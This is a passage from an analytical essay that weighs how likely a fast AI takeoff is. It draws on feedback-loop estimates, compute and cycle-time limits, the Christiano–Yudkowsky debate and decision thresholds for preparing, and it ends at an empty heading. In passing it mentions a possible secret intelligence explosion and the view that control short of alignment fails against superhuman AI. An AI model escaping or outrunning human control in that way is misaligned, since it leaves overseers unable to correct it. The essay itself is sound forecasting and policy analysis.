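For a process growing at a steady rate, *r* equals the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates that put the yearly improvement in algorithms anywhere from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending partly on the size of the models and on which stages of development the estimates cover. Suppose research effort triples every year, in line with estimates for staff and chips at leading laboratories. Then *r* is about 0.4 if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, 1 if threefold, and 2.1 if tenfold. The estimate of effort is also weak, because there are no public data on how much computing power laboratories use to run AI systems as researchers.

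In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* from historical data for three subfields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. According to Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last is entirely above 1.

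The central values, averaged over the three subfields, are *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months. But the value of *a* is suspiciously high. It means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, whereas economists normally assume that *a* is at most 1. One likely explanation is that computing power was also growing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate *r*, because some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on bigger machines.

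Correcting other errors could raise the estimate of *r*. Most estimates omit improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and they treat a better AI as just more copies of the old one. The available figures also measure how efficiently developers can train an AI, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run it. Forethought judges overall, from the evidence about diminishing returns, that the software loop is more likely than not to accelerate.

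Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power, and shows that both must improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion to occur. If only the share rises, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks, and if only efficiency rises, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research.

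His formula for that second limit implies that unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%, given his value for how easily one task can substitute for another. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains an earlier economic model in which, if the remaining human tasks are important enough, automation brings runaway growth only when it is complete. But Tadepalli finds that growth can keep accelerating without full automation, as long as the human share shrinks quickly enough.

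He estimates the speed of that shrinkage from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which METR has found doubles every four to seven months. This gives a return of 3.45, well above 1. The return from efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew every input at random from its uncertainty distribution, the loop sustained itself in 49% of the draws. That share rose from 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

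Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength by multiplying three quantities: the return to research, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. If capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from the speed-ups that AI engineers report gives about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the loop has roughly 60% of the strength it needs, and the figure has been rising.

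The futurist Ramez Naam reached a much lower estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He put current data into a model of the loop and found that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step, and that these would remain even if AI did all the research. He still expects very rapid progress, and says the data are poor and he could be wrong.

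In 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubted that an explosion was likely. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, and their model suggested that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that *b* is above zero, which nearly everyone in the dispute accepts. It counts against a self-sustaining loop only to the extent that it shows that *b* is larger than *a*. Rising costs alone cannot show that, because costs also rise when *r* is 1.5 and a laboratory increases its research effort to speed up progress.

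The table puts the estimates on one scale, on which a loop of strength 1 only just sustains itself.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Situation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Past progress and numbers of authors | AI does all the research | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Tadepalli | Trends in efficiency and task length | Automation continues at its recent speed | 1.07 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Speed-ups reported by engineers | Today | About 0.6 |
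| Naam | Current data on diminishing returns | Today | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table may arise because the entries describe different stages of automation. While people do a large part of the research, better AI adds only modestly to research effort, so the loop is weak. It strengthens as AI takes over more tasks. Someone could accept that the loop is below 1 today and still expect it to pass 1 at full automation. Naam and Forethought disagree about that later stage, and current measurements can't settle their disagreement.

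### Computing power

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, but the simple model assumes that research needs only thinking. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of released models. If AI multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand while the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher can run a thousandth as many experiments of a given size.

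How much this slows progress depends on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. Researchers with plenty of time can choose experiments more carefully, find errors before running them and learn more from each result. But if thinking and experiments are strong complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, the loop stalls however clever the researchers are. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

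The answer depended mainly on the size of the experiments. If new ideas have to be tested at close to the scale of the largest models, experiments must grow as those models do, and a software-driven explosion is impossible, according to the limited data available. An experiment needs less compute when software becomes more efficient, but Chan and colleagues point out that this does not help by itself, because the same improvement makes the main training run effectively larger, and the experiments have to grow with it.

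A better reply is that small experiments may be enough. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI could improve these predictions. But some of the most valuable ideas help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little, so someone testing it only on small machines might have underrated it. Nobody yet knows whether ideas like this will matter more than ideas that small experiments can identify.

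More capable AI also earns companies more money, which they can spend on chips to improve AI further. This feedback loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. But new chips and data centres take years to build, so this loop fits a takeoff over several years better than one within a year.

Data could run short as well. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI companies increasingly train models by having them practise on problems and learn from whether their answers are right. This works well where a computer can check the answer quickly, as it often can in AI research. In biology, the answer often has to come from a laboratory or a patient.

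This difference is a reason to doubt that a single number *A* can represent the whole of AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Hanson (2026), in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, suspects that great skill at mathematics and coding will carry over only weakly to other jobs. If he is right, the loop's strength could exceed 1 without taking AI far beyond human level in general.

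### The time each cycle takes

Even with enough computers, a cycle of improvement takes time. The strength of a feedback loop determines whether it grows, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. In the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. According to Yudkowsky, with the same multiplication and no delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

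Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Ord showed that if each cycle has a minimum length, progress cannot reach infinity by any date. This rules out the infinity in the simple model, but not a fast takeoff. Suppose a cycle takes three months. If each of the four cycles in a year doubles the level of the software, it improves 16-fold that year. If the first cycle instead brings one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, the year brings 15 doublings, an improvement of about 33,000 times.

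Developers might also shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by training more efficiently. Nobody has direct evidence of how much either method can shorten it. An outsider should be more doubtful about a takeoff in days, which needs very short cycles, than about one in ten months.

### Using the model without measured values

Without values for *a* and *b*, a person can't use the model to calculate the chance of a fast takeoff, but they can still draw a weak conclusion of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. If AI takes over research and adds greatly to the effort behind it, progress should at first be faster than it would have been with people alone, whether or not the loop sustains itself. The exception is if something other than researchers is already holding progress back. This conclusion is a reason to put less weight on trends that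 human researchers produced, but it doesn't show that the takeoff will last a year or less.

Borrowing someone else's values for *a* and *b* brings back the problem that Lucas identified. Researchers estimated them from a period in which people did the research, their numbers grew moderately and computing power was expanding fast. A world with millions of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would differ in all three respects. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. The form of the equation is uncertain too. Under an assumption in a post from Princeton's CITP, the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, as it might if designing machines had diminishing returns like those in chess. Intelligence would then grow barely faster than linearly.

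That result depends on how people measure intelligence, and there is no agreed scale for it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in a roughly straight line for decades. The ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so by that measure the programs have improved exponentially.

A reader might nevertheless take Tadepalli's 49% as the chance that the loop sustains itself. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the reader also needs a probability that a shortage of it would not block the loop, say 50%. They also need a probability that the acceleration would be quick enough to complete a takeoff within a year, say 50% again. Multiplying the three gives 12%. If there is a 5% chance of a fast takeoff in all other cases, for example through a large initial jump in research effort, the total is about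 17%.

Only the 49% comes from Tadepalli's calculation. Changing the three guesses to 80%, 80% and 15% makes the total 42%, and changing them to 20%, 20% and 1% makes it 3%. This range is about as wide as the one from the historical comparisons, and a more precise estimate of *r* would narrow it only a little. Measuring how much computing power new ideas need, and how long a cycle takes once AI runs it, would narrow it more.

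## Comparing the fast scenario with its alternative

Historical comparisons and models of AI research both leave the chance of a fast takeoff between a few per cent and nearly a half. Someone with only this range to go on can still ask which scenario, fast or gradual, better predicts what people have already seen, and what would follow from each for someone who had prepared and for someone who had not. Both questions are useful even when the starting credence is little better than a guess, so there is no need to abstain or wait for proof.

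### Alice and Bob

Christiano illustrated the question about prediction with two imaginary forecasters. Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between 0 and 1. As time passes without the world ending, Bob's view becomes less probable, although nothing has refuted it.

If Alice is right, the world is certain to survive to any time *t* before 1. If Bob is right, the chance of surviving that long is 1 − *t*, because a fraction *t* of his possible end dates has already gone by. Survival to time *t* therefore favours Alice by a likelihood ratio of

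1 ÷ (1 − *t*)

The ratio is 2 at the halfway point, so someone who began with even odds would by then have cut their credence in Bob's view to one in three. At *t* = 0.9 the ratio is 10, and their credence would be one in eleven.

Christiano applied this to takeoff by measuring progress in AI's yearly revenue instead of time. On the gradual view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. He assumed that on the fast view the explosion could come at any point between $10 million and $10 trillion, and he spread its probability evenly over those six factors of ten. His guess for 2023 revenue was about $1 billion, which is two factors of ten into the range, so *t* was 1/3 and the evidence favoured a gradual takeoff by 1.5 to 1. The ratio would be 3 to 1 at $100 billion and 6 to 1 at $1 trillion.

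Christiano complained that proponents of a fast takeoff did not acknowledge this loss. Their view was consistent with almost anything happening until the very end, so ordinary events could count against it but rarely for it. He granted that this looks unfair but thought it was unavoidable.

Under Bayes' rule, Bob's view gains support only if the world ends early, and that evidence would come too late to be of use. Starting from even odds, there is a 25% chance that the world ends before the halfway point, which would make Bob's view certain, and a 75% chance that it survives, which would lower the probability of his view to one in three. The weighted average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, which equals the starting credence, so the test isn't biased against Bob.

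The near future also doesn't become safer as Bob's view becomes less probable. With even starting odds, the chance that the world ends in the next hundredth of the interval rises from 0.5% at the beginning to about 0.9% at *t* = 0.9. Bob's view has lost most of its support by then, but the end dates it still allows all fall in the last tenth of the interval.

A critic who expected a fast takeoff objected that Christiano had invented the prediction he was testing. The critic thought that a belief about future human-level AI implied nothing about the sales of today's systems, which he regarded as a different kind of technology. Similarly, the law of conservation of energy does not predict how quickly tritium decays, and nobody would fault the law as vague for that reason. He added that a billion dollars was never in doubt, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year.

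Christiano replied that a takeoff is only fast in his sense if weaker AI has not already transformed the world. Anyone who predicts one must therefore think weaker AI will stop short of some level of impact, and should say where. If they put all their probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of revenue, their prediction loses no support until revenue passes $1 trillion, then loses it quickly. This seems right, but it means the ratios of 1.5 and 3 apply only to people who would have spread their probability as evenly as Christiano assumed.

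### What each side ruled out in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had already tried to find out where their predictions differed in a written conversation that September. It began with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky thought misdescribed his view. In the essay's fast scenario, world economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky answered that in his main scenario "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Until then, he expected regulation to keep AI from noticeably raising growth, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes years.

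He also complained that when he described one concrete way for smooth technical progress to end in a sudden leap, people mistook it for his whole forecast and thought they had refuted him by changing a detail.

Christiano's main argument was that if a system could improve itself explosively within a day, one built years earlier could probably have done so within a month, and would already have set off the explosion. He accepted that AI sometimes leaps ahead, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had, but he thought this happened when a large laboratory entered a field that individual programmers had previously led. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI could take over its own development, leaving few easy leaps.

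Yudkowsky argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but they are nowhere near getting 10% of the way to the Moon. He could not think of a cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also thought breakthroughs often came from the edge of a well-funded field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, so heavy investment in AI as a whole would not guarantee heavy investment in the approach that mattered.

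Christiano attributed the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans to the fact that evolution did not select apes for usefulness. Engineers do try to make AI useful, he argued, and the qualities that designers aim for tend to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a small change to a brain can open up a huge range of abilities at once. Both points can be true, because the human case shows that such designs exist, but not whether engineers will reach one before less general AI has changed the economy.

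Christiano and Yudkowsky then looked for something to bet on. Christiano expected revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant, to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He might bet on "literally anything else but that" against Christiano's forecast.

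Such a bet could have supported either man's view. Suppose Christiano gave smooth doubling a 40% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 10%. If revenue doubled smoothly, the result would favour Christiano by 4 to 1. Any other result would favour Yudkowsky by 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1. A vague view can therefore gain a little each time a sharper one misses, if its supporters commit to probabilities beforehand. They didn't agree on a bet that night, and Christiano concluded that a person who can't say in advance what to expect shouldn't later claim that events proved them right.

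The table sets out what each of them expected or ruled out.

| Possible observation | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI attracts trillions of dollars of revenue and investment before any explosion | Expected | Close to forbidden |
| World output grows 10% in one year because of AI | Very likely | Allowed, but hard to achieve |
| Coding assistants earn steadily more each year | Expected | No firm prediction |
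| An odd prototype with no profitable precursor becomes overwhelmingly powerful | Forbidden | Allowed, and likely if AI arrives soon |

Three of the four observations could come years before a takeoff, and all three would favour Christiano. Only the prototype would clearly favour Yudkowsky, and it would appear at the very end. When Christiano asked what people might see earlier, Yudkowsky could offer only signs that would appear perhaps six months before the end.

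### A fast takeoff that comes late

This comparison is about how much AI changes the world before takeoff, not how long takeoff lasts. Someone who expects AI to become an enormous industry before a fast takeoff also predicts rising revenue. Rising revenue is therefore weak evidence for choosing between that view and a gradual takeoff, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

*AI 2027* takes a view like this. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, takes nearly the opposite one, predicting that AI will transform the economy over decades. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, reports that members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for firm disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. They all thought that AI could soon match experts on most existing tests, but none would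 have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. So neither a high test score nor a silly mistake should move someone far towards either team's view. The teams disagree about what happens once AI automates AI research. The *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate sharply, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world feedback to limit its pace.

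Treating "fast" as a single hypothesis can therefore produce the wrong probability. Suppose someone gives 10% to a fast takeoff with no visible change beforehand, 10% to one that follows years of visible change, and 80% to a gradual one. AI revenue then reaches a level that is a third as likely under the first hypothesis as under either of the other two. The probability of a fast takeoff falls from 20% to about 14%. Applying the same ratio to both kinds of fast takeoff would have lowered it to about 8%.

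The label "gradual" is just as loose. Christiano, the leading gradualist, told Yudkowsky that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If that pattern continued, these and all later doublings would fit into one year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months), so the scenario he described might count as a fast takeoff by the one-year definition.

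*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a scenario between the usual extremes, in which AI drives a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It illustrates the pace by replaying the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A ten-year takeoff would not be fast by the one-year standard, but governments would struggle with it for many of the same reasons as with a faster one.

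A person needs to split a scenario into narrower ones only if the narrower ones would lead to different observations or call for different preparations, so they don't have to list every possible scenario.

### When preparing is worth the cost

Let *C* be the cost of some preparation, and let *L* be the loss it would avoid if takeoff is fast. Assume for now that it does nothing if takeoff is gradual. Someone who prepares pays *C* in either case. Someone who doesn't prepare pays nothing if takeoff is gradual and loses *L* if it is fast. If *p* is their credence in a fast takeoff, their expected loss is *p* × *L*. Preparing is worthwhile when *C* is smaller than this, which means when

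*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If preparing takes 1 unit of resources and avoids a loss of 100 units, the probability threshold for preparing is 1%. The threshold depends on the loss avoided, not the size of the disaster. If the preparation has only a one in ten chance of working, it avoids an expected loss of 10 units, so the threshold rises to 10%.

A person can often tell whether a credence is above a threshold without knowing the credence precisely. The estimates built on the feedback loop in AI research ran from 3% to 42%. That whole range is above the 1% threshold for the cheap measure, so someone who accepts the range should take the measure without settling on a figure. If the same protection cost 20, the threshold would be 20%, and the decision would depend on which side of the disagreement about takeoff speed they took. Thorstad and Yudkowsky could hold very different credences and still support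 many of the same cheap precautions.

Someone who withholds judgement and declines to give a credence must still either pay the 1 or keep it. Paying is the better choice only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 1%, so they act as if their credence were above 1% if they pay and below 1% if they don't. This doesn't prove that they have a credence. There are decision rules for people whose belief is a range that straddles the threshold, but these rules also end in a choice to pay or not.

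### Waiting for better evidence

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against putting off the decision until people know more. They describe an "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in which it will be too late to prepare for an intelligence explosion by the time people are certain one is coming. They compare waiting to trying to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door.

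The model can show how reliable a warning must be to justify waiting. Suppose that, if a fast takeoff is coming, there is a probability *w* of a clear warning early enough to prepare at the original cost, and that there are no false alarms. Someone who waits then expects to lose

*p* × (*w* × *C* + (1 − *w*) × *L*)

With *C* = 1, *L* = 100 and a credence of 5%, waiting has a lower expected loss than preparing now only if *w* is above about 81%. At a credence of 40%, *w* would have to be above 98%. The clearest signs may stay inside a laboratory, so few people could honestly claim to be that confident of being warned.

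Some preparations can safely wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little point in searching by hand now for drugs to treat problems that may arise after AI can search far faster. Other preparations need to start early, because treaties take years to negotiate and politicians serve terms of several years. Some agreements are possible only while no one knows which country will lead in AI. The United States and China might both promise now to share the benefits of advanced AI, but the winner would have no reason to make that promise afterwards.

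MacAskill and Moorhouse also claim that much of the preparation would waste few resources if it turned out to be unnecessary. Their example is an "if-then commitment", a promise to adopt certain safeguards if a test reveals a dangerous ability. Until then, the only work is designing and running the tests. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, if each step forward is small, people might never agree that something unusual has begun.

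The comparison with home insurance makes this case look slightly stronger than it is. An insurer knows roughly how often houses burn down and has signed a contract to pay if one does. Nobody can guarantee that a safeguard designed today will work on an AI that doesn't yet exist. *L* should account for that doubt, which raises the threshold.

### Preparation that does harm

Preparing for a fast takeoff can also do harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. They think its dangers, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies.

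If a measure does harm *H* in the gradual scenario, preparing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*) × *H*. The threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *H*) ÷ (*L* + *H*)

In the earlier example, the break-even probability was 1%. A harm of 20 raises it to 21/120, or 17.5%, which is well within the range that informed people defend. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore a serious one against sweeping restrictions, but it has little force against a measure that at worst wastes some money.

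Preparation can do harm in the fast scenario too, because measures against different dangers can conflict. Some people want to merge all advanced AI development into one project, so that competitors don't cut corners on safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this could put too much power in too few hands. They also suggest speeding up progress in algorithms now, to leave less room for sudden improvement later. Someone who thinks the world needs more time before advanced AI arrives would call that reckless. So a credence above the threshold for one measure does not justify every measure.

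### Very large stakes

If the loss is a billion times the cost, the threshold falls to one in a billion, and almost any story about the end of the world could then justify almost any expense. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet.

A probability that small is too unreliable to act on. If a measure has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, it may have a similar chance of causing one, and nobody could tell which is larger. Precise-looking inputs don't solve this. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal by two writers who have spent much of their careers examining environmental alarms, urges readers to scrutinize the mathematics behind such estimates. In the writers' experience, new risks usually look much like old ones, and the necessary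 measures are less sweeping than either the alarmists or their critics suppose.

The case for preparing for a fast takeoff does not have to rely on tiny probabilities. At a credence of 5%, a measure is worth taking if it would avoid a loss of more than 20 times its cost. Deciding whether to build a flood barrier involves the same sort of calculation. A person who worries about Pascal's mugging can cap the stakes at, say, a hundred times the cost and keep only the measures that are still worth taking. Anyone whose credence in a fast takeoff is one in a million would then spend nothing on preparing for one, which seems right.

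### Measures that help at either speed

Some measures are worth taking whether takeoff is fast or gradual. If a measure has a net benefit of *a* in the fast scenario and *b* in the gradual one, its expected benefit is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *a* and *b* are both positive, the total is positive whatever the value of *p*. So someone who refuses to assign any credence can still consistently support such a measure.

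Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose a programme that fits this description. They sort responses to AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They think many AI company leaders see only the power, while people who defend existing institutions at all costs see only the bottlenecks. Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but society to change at the speed of people and organisations. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which making AI systems pursue the right goals is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected.

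RAND (2026) reached a similar position in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*. Because experts disagree strongly about the speed of progress, it concludes that governments should aim to be able to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. It contrasts this with the present habit of waiting to see what happens. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists some quite ordinary measures: protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, medical countermeasures and better cyberdefence for organisations that can't afford their own. Cleaner air would prevent ordinary infections even if AI never improved again. It might also limit the harm from an attack with an engineered virus during a fast takeoff, when it would be too late to start refitting buildings.

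Better information is also useful at either speed. The joint essay in Asterisk supports independent audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both teams also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, although only one of them expects an explosion. Kapoor and his co-authors plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, partly to get early warning. Such measurements would make waiting less dangerous by raising *w*, and would help show which scenario is coming true.

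The disputed credence matters again when the budget is limited. Suppose one measure is worth 30 in a fast takeoff and 2 in a gradual one, while another is worth 5 and 6 respectively. Both are worth having, but someone who can afford only one should choose the first if their credence in a fast takeoff is above about 14%.

Resilience may also be of limited use in a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor think that alignment is only one of several kinds of control that can manage the effects of AI. The *AI 2027* team agrees about weaker systems, but expects every form of control except alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If the team is right, cleaner air and independent audits would still do some good, but would leave most of the danger in place.

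## Whether complete ignorance fixes a probability

A person with a limited budget may need to know whether the chance of a fast takeoff is nearer 10% or 40%. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander suggests that complete ignorance is enough to settle the number. He asks "are bloxors greeblic?", a question in invented words, and says that anyone who is totally uncertain should give the answer "yes" a probability of 50%. A person who gives another figure must have a specific reason for it, so they can't claim to be relying on uncertainty alone.

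The claim that complete ignorance fixes a probability relies on the principle of indifference, which says that a person with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give both the same probability. The principle gives inconsistent results for takeoff. A reader who knows nothing about the subject has no idea whether takeoff will last less than a year, between one and ten years, or more than ten. If they give each possibility 50%, the total is 150%, although only one can be true. If they give each a third, the total is 100%, but a takeoff of less than a year would have had a probability of a half if they had counted all slower takeoffs as one possibility.

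Alexander himself objected to estimating the danger from an alien starship by counting the things its crew might want, and the same objection applies here. Nobody knows enough about bloxors to divide the possibilities further, so assigning 50% may be harmless. But anyone who understands the words "less than a year" knows that durations can be divided in many ways.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), traces the principle from a 1678 note by Leibniz to its most impressive success, Buffon's needle problem. Buffon, a French naturalist, imagined dropping a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and every position and angle of the needle is equally likely, the needle crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 32%. People have since done the experiment several times, with results close to the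 calculated value.

The calculation works because nothing about the way needles fall favours one angle over another. A person who lacks information can't rely on a fact like that. Van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. If every edge length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's edge is 1 cm or less is 1/2. But the faces of such a cube have an area of at most 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, so if every area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4. Its volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, so if every volume is equally likely, the chance is 1/8. All three calculations are about the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one of them.

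Takeoff has the same problem. Suppose someone assumes only that it will last between a day and ten years. If they spread their credence evenly over durations, a year is a tenth of the range and the chance of a fast takeoff is about 10%. They could instead use a logarithmic scale, on which going from one day to ten counts as the same distance as going from ten days to a hundred. A year is 365 days and ten years are 3,650, so the chance becomes

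ln 365 ÷ ln 3,650 ≈ 0.72

They could also spread their credence evenly over speeds, from 1/3,650 of the process per day to all of it in one day. Speeds above 1/365 per day count as fast, and these speeds make up nearly the whole range.

| What the person treats as equally likely | Chance of a takeoff within a year |
|---|---|
| The two answers, "fast" and "not fast" | 50% |
| Every duration | 10% |
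| Every equal step on a logarithmic scale | 72% |
| Every speed | 99.8% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a similar example from climate science. Researchers can describe the ice in a cloud by how long it stays there or by how fast it falls. Someone who treats every length of stay as equally likely is treating some falling speeds as more likely than others.

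Defenders of the principle have found ingenious reasons to prefer one description in some cases, as Vallinder notes in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. There is a fairly good reason to prefer the logarithmic scale here, because it gives 72% whether the person starts from durations or from speeds. But the person still has to choose a shortest and a longest possible takeoff. If the shortest is a minute instead of a day, the probability rises to 85%. If the shortest is a day but the longest is a thousand years, it falls to 46%. With no lower limit, the method puts practically all the probability on durations shorter than any given length. The person can't look up the right lower limit either, because *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* finds no substantial minimum for the time AI might need to reach superhuman ability.

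### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky used a logarithmic scale of time to argue that a very fast takeoff should not seem surprising. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a post from the 2008 debate with Hanson, he introduces the idea behind this argument with a story about a reporter who asked a man in the street about his chances in a new Australian lottery. The man said "Fifty-fifty," because either he would win or he wouldn't. He had applied the principle of indifference to two outcomes instead of to millions of combinations of numbers. Telling him he will lose only corrects for the attention he is paying to one of those combinations, though it may sound like a bold forecast made without evidence. Yudkowsky calls such a statement an antiprediction. Another of his examples is that aliens won't look like people, because the human body is one of a vast number of possible designs.

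He then applied the idea to takeoff, arguing that AI could go from below human ability to above it in a week, even though that sounds far too short. A week is 10^49 Planck times, a unit from fundamental physics, and the timescale on which people live isn't special on an exponential scale running from the Planck time to the age of the universe. An AI improving itself explosively on 2-gigahertz processors, he argued, would probably need either fewer than 10^15 steps or more than 10^19, because the range in between is narrow. At that speed, 10^15 steps take about six days and 10^19 take about 160 years. A faster AI would overtake one that needed more than a century, which leaves a takeoff in less than a week.

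Yudkowsky called this a "pretty naive" version of the argument and offered it as an illustration. Its conclusion depends on the choice of scale. The range from the Planck time to the age of the universe covers about 61 powers of ten, and the region he calls narrow, from six days to 160 years, covers four of them, or 7%. But about 34 of the 61 are durations too short for a processor to complete a single step, and nobody expects a takeoff that fast. If a takeoff must instead last between a day and 160 years, the same region covers 84% of the scale, and the same reasoning implies that the takeoff's duration most likely falls within it.

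The lottery example works because the organisers make every combination equally likely. Nobody has done this for takeoff durations or designs of minds. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges points out that most things that work in biology are similar to other things that work. Hands and feet have basically the same bones, and the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% similar. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that a trait as human as humour might turn up in other minds if it is useful enough.

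In a more familiar form of the argument, all people occupy a narrow band on the scale of possible minds, so an AI climbing the scale should pass through the band quickly. But how narrow the band looks depends on the scale, and there is no agreed one. Even if there were, someone who doesn't know the rate of progress wouldn't know how long the crossing takes. An AI would cross a 10-point band in ten weeks if it gained a point a week, but would need a decade at a point a year. A takeoff also begins at roughly human level, so most of it happens above the band.

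Yudkowsky made a similar claim about growth curves, in a passage that Goetz quotes. He argued that a complicated process that feeds back into itself should "either flatline or blow up", and that a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right diminishing returns. Goetz objects that further learning about a single subject brings only logarithmic returns, so each additional gain takes exponentially more resources.

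The feedback model of AI research can show how wide a range of conditions would produce a gradual takeoff. In that model, *a* describes how much extra research effort helps and *b* how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of the software's level takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that a takeoff means a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings. The takeoff then lasts less than a year only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than about 0.67. It lasts between one and 20 years if *a* − *b* is anywhere from 0.67 down to −0.43. This wide range includes the 0.39 that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates imply. The range is narrow only if "gradual" means growth at a perfectly steady percentage rate, which requires *a* to equal *b*.

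### A range instead of a number

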